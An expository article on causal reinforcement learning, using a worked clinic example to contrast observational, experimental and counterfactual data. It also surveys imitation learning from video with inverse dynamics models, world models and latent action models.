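# Observational, experimental and counterfactual data in causal reinforcement learning

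## Three kinds of data and one worked example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from rewards. The agent chooses actions in an environment, receives a number after each one that measures how well things went, and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Causal reinforcement learning explicitly models what causes what in that environment, including causes the agent cannot see. Much of it concerns how the agent learns what its actions cause. The agent can watch others act, act and see what follows, or find out what would have happened in the same situation under a different action. Which action looks best can depend on which of these sources the agent uses, even with unlimited data and perfect measurement. A small example from a clinic shows how.

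### Agents, bandits and Markov decision processes

At each step the agent is in a state S, which consists of the facts about its situation that it can use to choose an action. It takes an action X and receives a reward Y. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The rule may involve chance. For example, a policy can give treatment 1 a probability of 0.7 in one state and 0.2 in another. In the standard formulation, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Over long periods, the sum usually includes a discount factor. With a daily factor of 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts for 0.81.

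The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the agent picks one of a few actions ("arms") and collects a reward. Only what it has learned carries over to the next round, so its problem is how to divide the rounds between arms that look good and arms it knows too little about. A doctor who sees each patient once and picks one of two drugs faces a bandit. A Markov decision process adds a state that changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026), the two settings differ in their assumptions about how actions affect the future, since in a Markov decision process the action influences the next state as well as the reward. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next. A shop manager who looks at the stock each evening and decides whether to reorder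 faces a problem of this kind.

### Structural causal models

None of this vocabulary has a place for a cause that the agent cannot see. A structural causal model supplies one. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take their definition from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the approach. The model consists of

- a set of observed variables, such as the action and the reward;
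- a set of unobserved variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- one function for each observed variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes, observed and unobserved;
- a probability distribution over U.

All the randomness in the model comes from U. Once U has a value, every other variable can be calculated, so a value of U represents one particular patient or day, with all the details relevant to the model.

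Their running example is a clinic that treats a chronic disease with one of two treatments, and Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, work through the same case. U is the patient's age, rescaled so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. The doctors decide by age, and recovery depends on both age and treatment:

X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise X = 0

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.3X, otherwise Y = 0

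Y = 1 means recovery. Under treatment 0 a patient recovers if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if U is below 0.1. Both papers leave the 0.3 as a free coefficient between 0 and 0.4, but fixing it makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Treatment 0 is the better drug because it cures everyone treatment 1 cures and some other patients too. The equations divide 100 typical patients into four groups.

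| Age U | Patients | Doctors give | Recovers under 0? | Recovers under 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 10 | treatment 1 | yes | yes |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 30 | treatment 1 | yes | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40 | treatment 1 | no | no |
| 0.8 and above | 20 | treatment 0 | no | no |

The usual models of reinforcement learning have no equation for the action X, which they leave for the agent to choose. A structural causal model has an equation for X that describes how actions are chosen when the learning agent does not intervene. In the clinic, that equation represents the doctors' habit of deciding by age. The rule that produced the actions in a set of records is called the behaviour policy.

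Suppose privacy rules hide the patients' ages, so that the agent's log contains only treatments and outcomes. Age is then an unobserved confounder, which is a cause the learner cannot see that affects both the action and the outcome. Whether a variable is an unobserved confounder depends on who is learning, and age would not be one for the doctors, who know it. A hidden cause that affects only the outcome is not a confounder. For example, a gene that influenced recovery but not the choice of drug would make the outcomes noisier without biasing the comparison between the treatments.

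In practice the agent doesn't have the model's equations, but an engineer can often supply a causal diagram. The diagram has a node for each observed variable, an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation, and a dashed two-headed arrow between two variables that share an unobserved cause. The clinic's diagram has an arrow from X to Y and a dashed two-headed arrow between them. Since an arrow marks only a possible influence, the diagram's main assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which rules an influence out.

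A diagram contains much less information than a model. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that changing the minus sign in the recovery equation to a plus, so that patients under treatment 1 recovered whenever U was below 0.7, would make treatment 1 the better choice without changing the diagram.

### What the log shows

An agent that reads a long log from this clinic can calculate the recovery rate among patients who received each treatment. This rate is E[Y|x], the expected reward given that action x was observed.

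The rate for treatment 0 is zero because the doctors give it only to patients with U of 0.8 or more, while recovery under treatment 0 requires U below 0.4.

For treatment 1 the rate is the share of patients with U below 0.1 among those with U below 0.8, or 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. In the table, 80 patients get treatment 1 and ten of them recover. (At this step Bareinboim and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, though the formula they arrive at is right; Park and Lee have the clean version.)

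In the log, the recovery rate is 12.5 percentage points higher for treatment 1, even though it is the worse drug. The doctors give the better drug only to the oldest fifth of their patients, none of whom would recover on either drug, so its recovery rate of 0 reflects who received it and not how well it works. Treatment 1's rate of 0.125 is slightly too high as an estimate for all patients, because the group that receives it excludes the oldest fifth. Logging a million more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

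Adding age to the log would reveal the problem but not fully solve it. The agent could detect that the two groups of patients have no ages in common, but the log would still contain no patients under 0.8 who took treatment 0. The choice of treatment matters only for patients under 0.8.

### What happens when the agent imposes a treatment

The operation do(x) represents taking action x. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and changes nothing else, so the recovery equation and the distribution of ages stay the same. E[Y|do(x)] is the expected reward in the altered model.

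If X is set to 0 for everyone, patients with U below 0.4 recover, and because age is uniform over the whole population, the recovery rate is 0.4. If X is set to 1 for everyone, the rate is 0.1. Treatment 0 therefore has the higher recovery rate, whereas treatment 1 had the higher rate in the observational data. The confounding bias is the difference between the interventional and observational means, E[Y|do(x)] − E[Y|x], which is 0.4 for treatment 0 and −0.025 for treatment 1.

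An agent that does not know the equations can still find these rates by experiment. It tosses a coin for each of 1,000 patients to decide whether to treat them. The coin toss does not depend on age, so each group of about 500 has the same mix of ages as the population. About 200 patients recover in one group and 50 in the other. Randomisation cuts the link between a patient's age and the treatment, and do(x) represents the same cut in the equations.

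The same operation works for policies. If the agent gives treatment 1 with probability p, regardless of the patient, the recovery rate is 0.4 − 0.3p. An agent that matched the doctors' overall proportions by giving treatment 1 to a random 80 per cent of patients would reach 0.16. The doctors reach only 0.1, the ten recoveries in the table. Both use the two treatments in the same proportions, but the results differ because only the doctors' choices depend on age.

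The same problem can arise when the log includes a state, which the bandit lacks. Bareinboim and colleagues give a second example, in which a shop's log records each day's stock level (the state), whether the manager ordered, and whether the shop made a profit. Each day an unrecorded disturbance, present with probability 0.9, determines whether ordering or not ordering will be profitable at the current stock level. The manager's decision also depends on the disturbance, and it is wrong every time. The shop makes a profit only when a price fluctuation, which occurs on one day in ten, reverses the result.

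The average profit in the log is therefore 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order, so the manager's choices appear to make no difference. Yet if a machine imposes the rule "order when the shelf is full, hold back when it is empty", the profit is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 a day, compared with 0.18 under the opposite rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted profit is 1 under the manager and 8.2 under the machine. The example is contrived, but in more realistic shops too, recording the state protects the learner from misleading averages like these only if the state includes whatever the behaviour policy responded to.

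### What the other treatment would have done

Neither rate measures how the patients to whom the doctors are about to give treatment 1 would have fared on treatment 0. The notation E[Y_x|x′] stands for the expected reward that action x would have brought to those who were about to get x′.

The doctors pick treatment 1 for patients with U below 0.8. Of these, the ones with U below 0.4 would recover on treatment 0, so the group's recovery rate on treatment 0 would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Their recovery rate on treatment 1, which they actually get, is 0.125. This needs no new calculation because the counterfactual rate equals the observed rate when the action in question is the one actually taken, a principle known as consistency.

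| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in the log | 0 | 0.125 |
| Imposed on everyone | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Among patients about to get treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Among patients about to get treatment 0 | 0 | 0 |

The imposed rate is an average of the counterfactual rates, weighted by how often the doctors choose each treatment: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. With only two treatments, one can solve this equation for the 0.5 using a log and an experiment, without knowing the model. With three or more, the equation has several unknowns, so it no longer determines each counterfactual rate.

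The counterfactual rates don't change the clinic's decision. Treatment 0 is better for patients whom the doctors would have given treatment 1, and the choice makes no difference for the others, so "always treatment 0" remains the best policy at 0.4. The extra rows show who benefits. In other environments, the best action differs between people with different intentions, so a learner that ignores intentions loses reward.

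### Three definitions and Pearl's three levels

The division of data that matches these rates comes from Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*. They had in mind an agent that learns while it acts and also has records of other agents. They define

- observational data as what the agent gathers by passively examining the actions and rewards of other agents, for whom it could be exchanged;
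- experimental data as what comes from randomisation or "from a fixed, non-reactive policy";
- counterfactual data as the rewards that belong to actions under one particular setting of the unobserved confounders.

In these definitions, "exchangeable" means that the agent could take the place of those it observes and the same hidden influences would affect it in the same way. A log from a clinic with a different population, or one whose doctors have different habits, may not meet this condition. "Non-reactive" means that the rule for choosing actions does not respond to the hidden causes, as with the coin in the clinic.

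The definitions must be slightly broader for later work, because many logs now come from machines and many experiments adapt as they run. Observational data are records of actions and rewards in which someone or something other than the learning agent chose the actions. Experimental data are records in which the learning agent, or a random device, set the action by a known rule. That rule may use a recorded state or earlier results, as most bandit algorithms do, as long as it does not use the hidden cause in the current case. Counterfactual data are rewards for an action other than the one taken or intended in that same situation.

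Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Doing covers the effects of actions, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. The clinic's seen, imposed and counterfactual rates belong to these levels in that order, and the three kinds of data are the natural evidence for each.

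The definitions match the levels closely but not exactly, because they classify records rather than questions, and a record can sometimes be used to answer a question from a higher level. If nothing hidden affects both action and reward, then E[Y|do(x)] equals E[Y|x], and an ordinary log is as good as an experiment. But this condition is an assumption about how the log was produced, and the log alone cannot establish it. If the condition fails, the log alone can at most narrow an action's effect to a range.

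The third level also covers more than one kind of quantity, and some cannot be computed from the rates given so far. One example is the probability that a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover would have recovered under treatment 0. In the table, 70 patients are in this position and 30 of them would have recovered, so the probability is 30/70, or about 0.43. If treatment 1 instead cured the patients with U between 0.4 and 0.5 and not those below 0.1, every rate given so far would stay the same, whether observed, under imposed treatment, or split by what the doctors were about to do. But treatment 1 would then fail all 40 of the patients whom treatment 0 would have cured, and the probability would rise to 40/70, or about 0.57.

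No log or trial of these two treatments could distinguish the two clinics, because they differ in how each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, and we observe only one outcome per patient. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) worked out exactly which counterfactual probabilities physical experiments can reveal. They point out that no experiment can both treat and not treat the same person. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) concludes that part of any counterfactual model is a choice that the data cannot refute, and proposes separating that choice from the part that experiments constrain.

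### Simulated, measured or judged

Counterfactual data can reach an agent by routes that differ a good deal in how much trust they deserve.

An agent with a model can simulate counterfactual outcomes by holding the hidden causes fixed, changing the action and recalculating. In robotics, as *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains, this means comparing two actions under the same hidden disturbances, such as friction and a small error in the robot's pose. However, a model can fit all the observed data and still assign the wrong disturbance to a given episode.

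In an example from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), the outcome is a point in the plane, scattered by noise that forms a round, bell-shaped cloud. Rotating the cloud by an angle that depends on the action doesn't change how it looks for any action, so no test on factual data can detect the rotation. But the rotation does change where the same point would have landed under the other action. Simulated counterfactuals are therefore only as reliable as the assumptions that tie the hidden causes to the outcomes, and a model can fit the factual data well even if those assumptions are wrong.

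Forney and colleagues found a way to measure rates of the form E[Y_x|x′], even though nobody can go back and treat the same patient again. The agent stops just before acting, records the action it intended, and then picks an action at random. In the clinic, each doctor would write down the treatment they were about to give and then toss a coin to choose the treatment. Half of the patients who were meant to get treatment 1 but were assigned treatment 0 would recover, which is the 0.5 in the table. The agent never learns the patient's age, which is the hidden cause, but it can infer from the intended treatment whether the age is above or below 0.8.

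This is an experiment that also records the intended action, which someone must report before acting. It does not determine quantities that depend on both of a single patient's potential outcomes, such as the 0.43 above. Park and Lee point out that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined and still be impossible to measure in any experiment.

Finally, an expert can estimate the counterfactual outcome. A clinician reads the file of a patient who received treatment 1 and estimates how that patient would have done on treatment 0. This requires neither a model nor a new trial, and the clinician can use information missing from the log, such as the patients' ages, which the clinic's doctors know. But the estimate is an opinion about an outcome that never occurred, and doctors who had learned about the two treatments from their own patients' results would have seen treatment 0 fail every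 time.

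## Deciding which kind of data a decision needs

Logs are usually easy to obtain. An experiment loses reward each time it tries a bad action, and counterfactual data require either extra recording or extra assumptions. It is therefore worth working out which kind of data a decision needs before collecting any. Four questions are enough to do this in most cases.

1. Who chose the actions in the data? If the data are experimental, the agent can compare actions directly among cases that the rule for choosing actions treated alike.
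2. If someone else chose, did they see anything the learner does not? A log can replace an experiment if it contains everything the choices depended on and includes every action in every state. Otherwise its averages may mislead.
3. Will the final policy use someone's own inclination? A policy that takes a doctor's first thought as an input needs the recovery rates among patients for whom the doctor leans one way, which are counterfactual rates.
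4. Can the agent afford to experiment? If it can't, it has to rely on assumptions about how the log came about.

### One missing column

Whether a log is usable can depend on a single column. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. A quarter of patients have the resistance. Doctors can't observe it, but 95 per cent of resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. The doctors give the drug to nine in ten patients with high blood pressure and to one in ten without.

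In a log that omits blood pressure, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones. But only 25 per cent would survive if every patient took the drug, and 40 per cent would survive if nobody took it.

If the log records blood pressure, the problem disappears, because nothing else that affects survival influences the doctors' choices. All patients with high blood pressure survive on the drug, and 70 per cent survive without it. Among the rest, about 2 per cent survive on the drug and 31 per cent without it. An agent can learn from these rates to treat only patients with high blood pressure, which would save 47 per cent of all patients. The doctors depart from that rule one time in ten and save 44 per cent.

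### Three clinics with the same log

Without such a column, a log can provide no basis for choosing between actions. Doctors in a second clinic decide by age in the same way as those in the first, but age does not affect recovery there. In the second clinic, treatment 0 never works, and treatment 1 works with probability 0.125 for every patient. For every 100 patients, both clinics' logs show 20 on treatment 0 with no recoveries and 80 on treatment 1 with ten recoveries.

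In a third clinic, neither treatment has any effect. Ten patients in every 100 recover on their own, and all ten are among the 80 the doctors give treatment 1.

| Clinic | Log, treatment 0 | Log, treatment 1 | Imposed, treatment 0 | Imposed, treatment 1 | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.1 | neither |

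The engineer cannot tell these clinics apart from the log alone, however many patients it contains, but could do so with an added assumption. If the engineer knew that the doctors' choices were unrelated to their patients' prospects, only the second clinic would remain possible.

A trial could also help tell the clinics apart. Suppose the agent gives treatment 0 to ten patients picked at random. In the first clinic, the chance that none of them recovers is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent. In the second, no one given treatment 0 recovers. The third clinic would take longer to rule out, since ten failures in a row happen there about a third of the time. If the second clinic is the real one, the trial means 1.25 fewer recoveries on average. If the first is, staying with treatment 1 means 30 fewer recoveries for every 100 patients. Unless treatment 0 has some other danger, the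 trial is worth running.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues (2020) prove the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result about Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers to all lower-level questions also gives the same answers to all higher-level questions. The theorem states that for almost every model, no level collapses. A log of lower-level data therefore almost always fits rival models that disagree on some higher-level question. The theorem covers models that have no causal loops and a finite number of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values.

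"Almost every" here means that the models with a collapse have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them. Such models do exist, for example one in which X is a fair coin toss and Y copies X. Experiments would show that Y always equals whatever value someone imposes on X, so the experimental results would also determine the counterfactuals.

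A log alone never determines the effects an experiment would measure, because for any model there is another with the same log and different effects. If the observed variables are related, the other model can have a single hidden cause that sets them all, with none affecting another, as in the third clinic. If they are unrelated, the other model can contain an effect that a hidden cause masks. For example, if half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients in a log recover, the treatment could be useless, or it could be one that would raise the recovery rate to three quarters if everyone took it.

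The theorem concerns data without assumptions, so it is not a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference consists of finding assumptions, such as a causal diagram, that make a log sufficient. The theorem also doesn't imply that every causal question stays open, because a single open question is enough to prevent a collapse. For example, if all patients in a log received treatment 1, the log gives the effect of imposing treatment 1 on that population but no information about treatment 0. Whether a particular decision is open has to be worked out case by case.

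### When the agent gathers its own data

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in three steps that an agent learning from its own actions can treat ordinary averages as causal effects.

- Rewards come after actions and so cannot cause them. If an action and its reward are related for some reason other than the action's effect, an earlier cause must lie behind both.
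- The agent's policy can use only inputs that the agent receives, so the agent has access to everything its choices depended on. Random exploration adds noise to the action, but this noise affects the reward only through the action.
- Among cases with the same inputs, therefore, no hidden cause of the reward can also have influenced the choice. If the state s contains those inputs, E[Y|s,x] equals E[Y|s,do(x)].

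One example is a player near the goal. The player and the goalkeeper each have an even chance of being fit. The player shoots only when fit, and a shot goes in only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not. A fit player therefore scores half the time, whether the player chooses to shoot or is made to. Match records that omit fitness also show half of the shots from near the goal going in. But if a coach who learns from these records orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will succeed, because half of the players are unfit.

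The argument also covers data the agent stored under earlier versions of its policy, as long as those versions used the same inputs. It can even cover other people's records when nothing is hidden. Schulte and Poupart cite AlphaGo, a Go program first trained on games by human masters. Nothing is hidden in Go because both players see the whole board. However, win rates need more care than single moves. If strong players favour a certain move, its win rate will be higher partly because of how those players play the rest of the game.

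Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, state the condition as a practical test of whether the learner itself could carry out the behaviour policy. If it could, it can estimate expected rewards in the usual way. A program that explores for itself and stores all its inputs passes the test, so it needs no causal model to estimate the effects of its actions. Several common situations fail the test or raise questions it doesn't cover.

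Logs of other agents' behavior may omit information the agents acted on. For example, drone footage of expert drivers may show the position of every car but not the brake lights the drivers were reacting to.

Hidden inputs can also make an agent's own data misleading. If the player's records include location but omit fitness, averaging over them gives the same misleading value of one half that the coach got. The same can happen when engineers delete a sensor reading to save storage, or when an operator overrides the program without recording it.

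A change of policy class raises a similar problem. Suppose the next policy cannot use the player's fitness. The old records can still give the right answer of one quarter, but only if they include fitness and some shots taken while the player was unfit. A new policy may also need inputs that the old one ignored. In a two-stage treatment that Bareinboim and colleagues describe in their 2026 introduction, the second treatment succeeds only if it is matched to the patient's initial condition. A policy that uses the initial condition always succeeds, while one that uses only the current condition, which is unrelated to the initial one, succeeds half the time. Nobody could identify the better policy from records that omit the initial condition.

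Questions asked in hindsight are another exception, even for an agent with perfect records of its own actions. Suppose a fit player near the goal passes, and the team scores a moment later. In the example, this can happen only if the goalkeeper is unfit, so the player would certainly have scored by shooting. Before the goal, the estimated chance of scoring by shooting would have been one half. Schulte and Poupart show that ordinary conditional averages are not enough to answer such questions in general, because the outcome carries information about the hidden state.

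### Is causal knowledge optional?

Bareinboim and colleagues argue more strongly that causal knowledge is indispensable and that the designer has no choice about using it. The usual description of a Markov decision process includes transition probabilities and average rewards but not whether those numbers come from watching or from acting, which made a large difference in their shop example. They therefore define a learning task by whether the agent sees or does, what it assumes about the causal structure, which policies it may use, and what counts as reward.

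The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would agree that an agent can trust the rates of 0.4 and 0.1 it gets by tossing its own coin in the first clinic. Schulte and Poupart's result depends on the assumption that the agent has no hidden inputs. That is a causal assumption, and Bareinboim and colleagues want such assumptions stated.

The real disagreement is about agents that do not know what influences their choices, such as a gambler whose bets depend on how drunk he is. Schulte and Poupart accept that people can lack this knowledge, but reply that a program's interface defines its possible inputs. This is convincing for software with complete logs, but much less so where a person makes the final choice or can override the program.

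Causal diagrams also have uses unrelated to confounding. *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL* (Xu, Maasch and Gan) uses one to find the smallest set of variables that gives an online agent a valid Markov state.

### Checking a log against a small experiment

With data from a small experiment, the agent can test the log for confounding. For each action, it compares the average reward in the log, E[Y|x], with the average when it imposes the action, E[Y|do(x)]. If no hidden cause affects both action and reward, the two should agree apart from chance. A larger difference suggests confounding, provided that both datasets cover the same population. Volunteers for a trial, for example, may differ from a clinic's usual patients, and that alone could produce a difference.

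In the first clinic, the check works very quickly for treatment 0. A long log contains no recoveries, so even one recovery under imposed treatment 0 is enough to show the problem. Treatment 1 is harder to check because the two rates, 0.125 and 0.1, are close. With 500 patients, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.013, roughly half the gap, and a test at the usual 5 per cent level would miss the difference more often than not. Detecting it with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,300 patients, even if the log is long enough to make its own error negligible. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number.

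A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the log is sound. A more useful question is whether a gap that the trial cannot rule out would change which action looks best. An agent that runs the test on 20 combinations of state and action should also expect about one false alarm even if nothing is wrong.

Even exactly equal averages do not prove that there is no confounder, because a confounder's effects can cancel out. For example, suppose the doctors in the first clinic still give treatment 1 to patients whose age U is below 0.8, but the recovery rule is different. Patients recover under treatment 0 if U is between 0.48 and 0.88, and under treatment 1 if U is between 0.72 and 0.82. Age still determines both the treatment and the outcome.

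| Patients | Log, treatment 0 | Log, treatment 1 | Imposed, treatment 0 | Imposed, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| U of 0.7 or more | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Over all patients, the log and the experiment agree perfectly. But if the clinic starts to record whether U is at least 0.7, and the agent uses the log to choose a treatment for that group, it will wrongly pick treatment 1. The agent should therefore compare the log with the experiment separately in every state that its final policy will distinguish, which takes many more patients than a single overall comparison.

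### The least data for each decision

| Decision | Least data that can settle it |
|---|---|
| Choose an action or policy when the log contains everything the behaviour policy used and covers every action in every state | Observational data |
| The same choice when the behaviour policy used something hidden, but a trusted causal diagram permits an adjustment formula | Observational data that include the variables in the formula |
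| The same choice when no such assumption is available | Experimental data, unless the log narrows the effects enough to rank the actions |
| Improve a policy that uses the same inputs as the agent's own exploration | The agent's own experimental data, with all inputs stored |
| Move to a policy with fewer inputs | The old records with all their original inputs, if they cover every action; otherwise a new experiment |
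| Choose between two actions using a person's intended action | A log and an experiment from the same population |
| Choose among three or more actions using a person's intended action | In general, an experiment that records the intended action |
| Judge whether another action would have changed the outcome of one particular case | In general, no data alone; a structural causal model, or assumptions that do the same work |

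## Learning by watching other agents

Large amounts of observational data already exist for many skills. People upload recordings of themselves driving, playing games and writing code. How much a learner can get from these recordings depends on what they contain.

A learner with a full record of the state, action and reward at every step can try to estimate how well policies other than the demonstrator's would do. Without the rewards, it can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a driver whose reward is the distance to the car in front, multiplied by an unknown number. The driver should keep a large distance if the number is positive and a small one if it is negative, but the driving records are the same in both cases. The learner therefore has to assume that the demonstrator drives well and try to do at least as well, which is called imitation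 learning.

Video also leaves out the actions. It shows a car turning but not how far the driver turned the wheel, so the learner must first infer the actions. Leaving out part of the state can do the most harm, because the learner can't tell from the recording that the demonstrator saw something the camera missed.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which turns the task into ordinary prediction.

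1. Collect pairs of states and the actions that the demonstrator took in them.
2. Train a model, usually a neural network, to predict the action from the state.
3. Test the predictions on pairs that the training did not use.
4. Put the model in control. At each step it receives the current state and draws an action from its predicted probabilities.

Copying a demonstrator can work without any reward data because a perfect clone earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the reward is. One can estimate a new policy's average reward from a log of the demonstrator's episodes by weighting each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions. If the demonstrator chose an action with probability 0.6 and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.3, that action halves the episode's weight. For a perfect clone, these probabilities are always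 equal, so every episode has a weight of 1 and the estimate is just the demonstrator's own average.

The argument holds only if no hidden cause affects both the demonstrator's actions and what follows them, and the clone's inputs include every observed variable that the demonstrator used. It still holds if the demonstrator makes random mistakes. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a driver accelerates 90 per cent of the time and fails to do so otherwise by chance. A clone that accelerates at random 90 per cent of the time earns the same reward.

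Real clones are imperfect, and their mistakes take them into states that no demonstrator visited. Their predictions are less reliable there, so they make further mistakes. A common remedy is DAgger, which runs the clone, collects the actions the expert would have taken in the states it reached, and adds them to the training data.

### Recovering the actions from video

An inverse dynamics model fills in the actions missing from a video by predicting each one from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. For example, if a letter appears in a text box, somebody probably pressed that key.

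OpenAI used this method on a large scale in Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022), a Minecraft project. Paid players recorded their screens and key presses, and OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on the recordings. OpenAI used that model to label 270,000 hours of YouTube video and trained a clone on the result. The paid players' dataset contains 2,541 hours, less than 1 per cent of the YouTube total. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the best VPT clone that had never practised in the game made sticks, an early crafting step, in 53 per cent of hour-long episodes but rarely got further.

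Later projects have moved beyond a single game. *D2E* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model that can label actions in games that were not in its training data, and *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks, scrolls and typing from screen recordings. *NitroGen* (2026) applies behavioural cloning to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

The largest corpus belongs to FDM-1, a model for general computer use released in February 2026. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a corpus of 11 million hours and a labeller for it, trained on 40,000 hours of recordings with known actions. The hand-labelled share is below 0.4 per cent. After training on part of the corpus and then on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 steered a car around a block in San Francisco.

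The company also compared machine labels with those from paid workers. Models trained on machine labels were better at mouse control and operating interfaces, but their typing improved more slowly, which Standard Intelligence attributes to noise in the labels.

Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pixels to Keys* that average accuracy can hide this kind of weakness. If a driver brakes in 1 per cent of frames, a labeller that misses every braking frame can still be 99 per cent accurate, but a clone that never learns to brake is useless. Measuring accuracy separately for each action is a better test.

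Even perfect labels only turn video into an ordinary log. They show what the player did but not what the player knew.

### Practising inside a model learned from recordings

An agent can also learn how its environment works from recordings. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent that Hafner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, first learns a world model, which predicts the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on episodes that the world model generates, without playing the real game.

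The world model needs few action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of the paid players' video but included the actions for only part of it. They scored the predicted frames on a scale where 0 is the result for a model trained without actions and 100 is the result for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53 on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75 on a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, about 4 per cent of the total, it scored 85 and 100. Another version was trained with actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It scored 76 and 80 on the same measures in the game's two other worlds, which look very different and appeared in its training only as unlabelled video.

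Dreamer 4's headline result comes from a separate experiment that used all the recorded actions, with event records as rewards. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game, but the result does not show that unlabelled video is enough. An earlier agent in the series had no human recordings, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of it found a diamond within 100 million steps of practice in the real game.

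Two details of Dreamer 4's design help keep the world model from treating the players' goals as causes. The part that predicts future frames does not receive the current task as an input, although the policy does. If the predictor received the task, it could learn that diamonds appear because the task is to find them. The world model also learns from an unselected sample of episodes, while the policy learns from selected successful ones, because training the world model on successes would make its predictions too optimistic.

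These precautions don't remove every hidden cause. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of 9.6 seconds. A player who saw ore a minute ago and returns to dig there acts on information that the model no longer has, so the model could overestimate how often digging at such a spot yields ore. Errors also grow when the agent's improved policy reaches situations that the recordings don't cover. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a newer robotics method, World-VLA-Loop, addresses this by adding the updated policy's episodes to the world model's training data.

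### Actions without names

A latent action model goes further and learns from video without knowing which actions exist. It trains two networks together. An inverse model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a forward model tries to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is too small to contain the whole second frame, it should keep only what explains the change. *Segment to Focus* (2026) sets out the usual way to build an agent from this:

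- train the two networks on unlabelled video;
- use the inverse model to attach a code to every transition, and train a policy to predict the codes;
- use a small set of labelled episodes to translate codes into real actions.

If only a robot arm moves, the code will represent the arm's action. But people walking behind the arm may account for more of the changing pixels than the arm does. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on four simulated walking, running and hopping tasks with moving background videos, camera shake and changes in the agent's colour added. The standard method performed worse than cloning the few labelled episodes.

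The improved version made it eight times easier to read the true actions from the codes, but at most doubled the agent's performance. One of the changes enlarged the codes from 128 to 8,192 numbers, so they contained much of the background as well as the true action.

Using the labels earlier helped far more. Nikulin and colleagues also used the labelled episodes, which the last stage needs anyway, to train the codes. With labels on about 2.5 per cent of the data, the agent reached 0.44 of the performance of a clone that had every label, roughly four times the result without this step. But when the unlabelled video showed different simulated bodies from the one the agent had to control, the method did no better than cloning the labelled episodes alone.

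*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains the result mathematically for linear models. Training a latent action code to reconstruct the next frame makes it capture changes that the agent didn't cause, while training it on true actions encourages it to stay the same across backgrounds.

Confounding can occur when a model learns to represent actions from video. Suppose drivers brake when pedestrians step into the road. The model may learn a single code that merges braking with the appearance of a pedestrian. That code predicts the video well, but it doesn't correspond to anything a driver can do, because drivers don't control when pedestrians appear.

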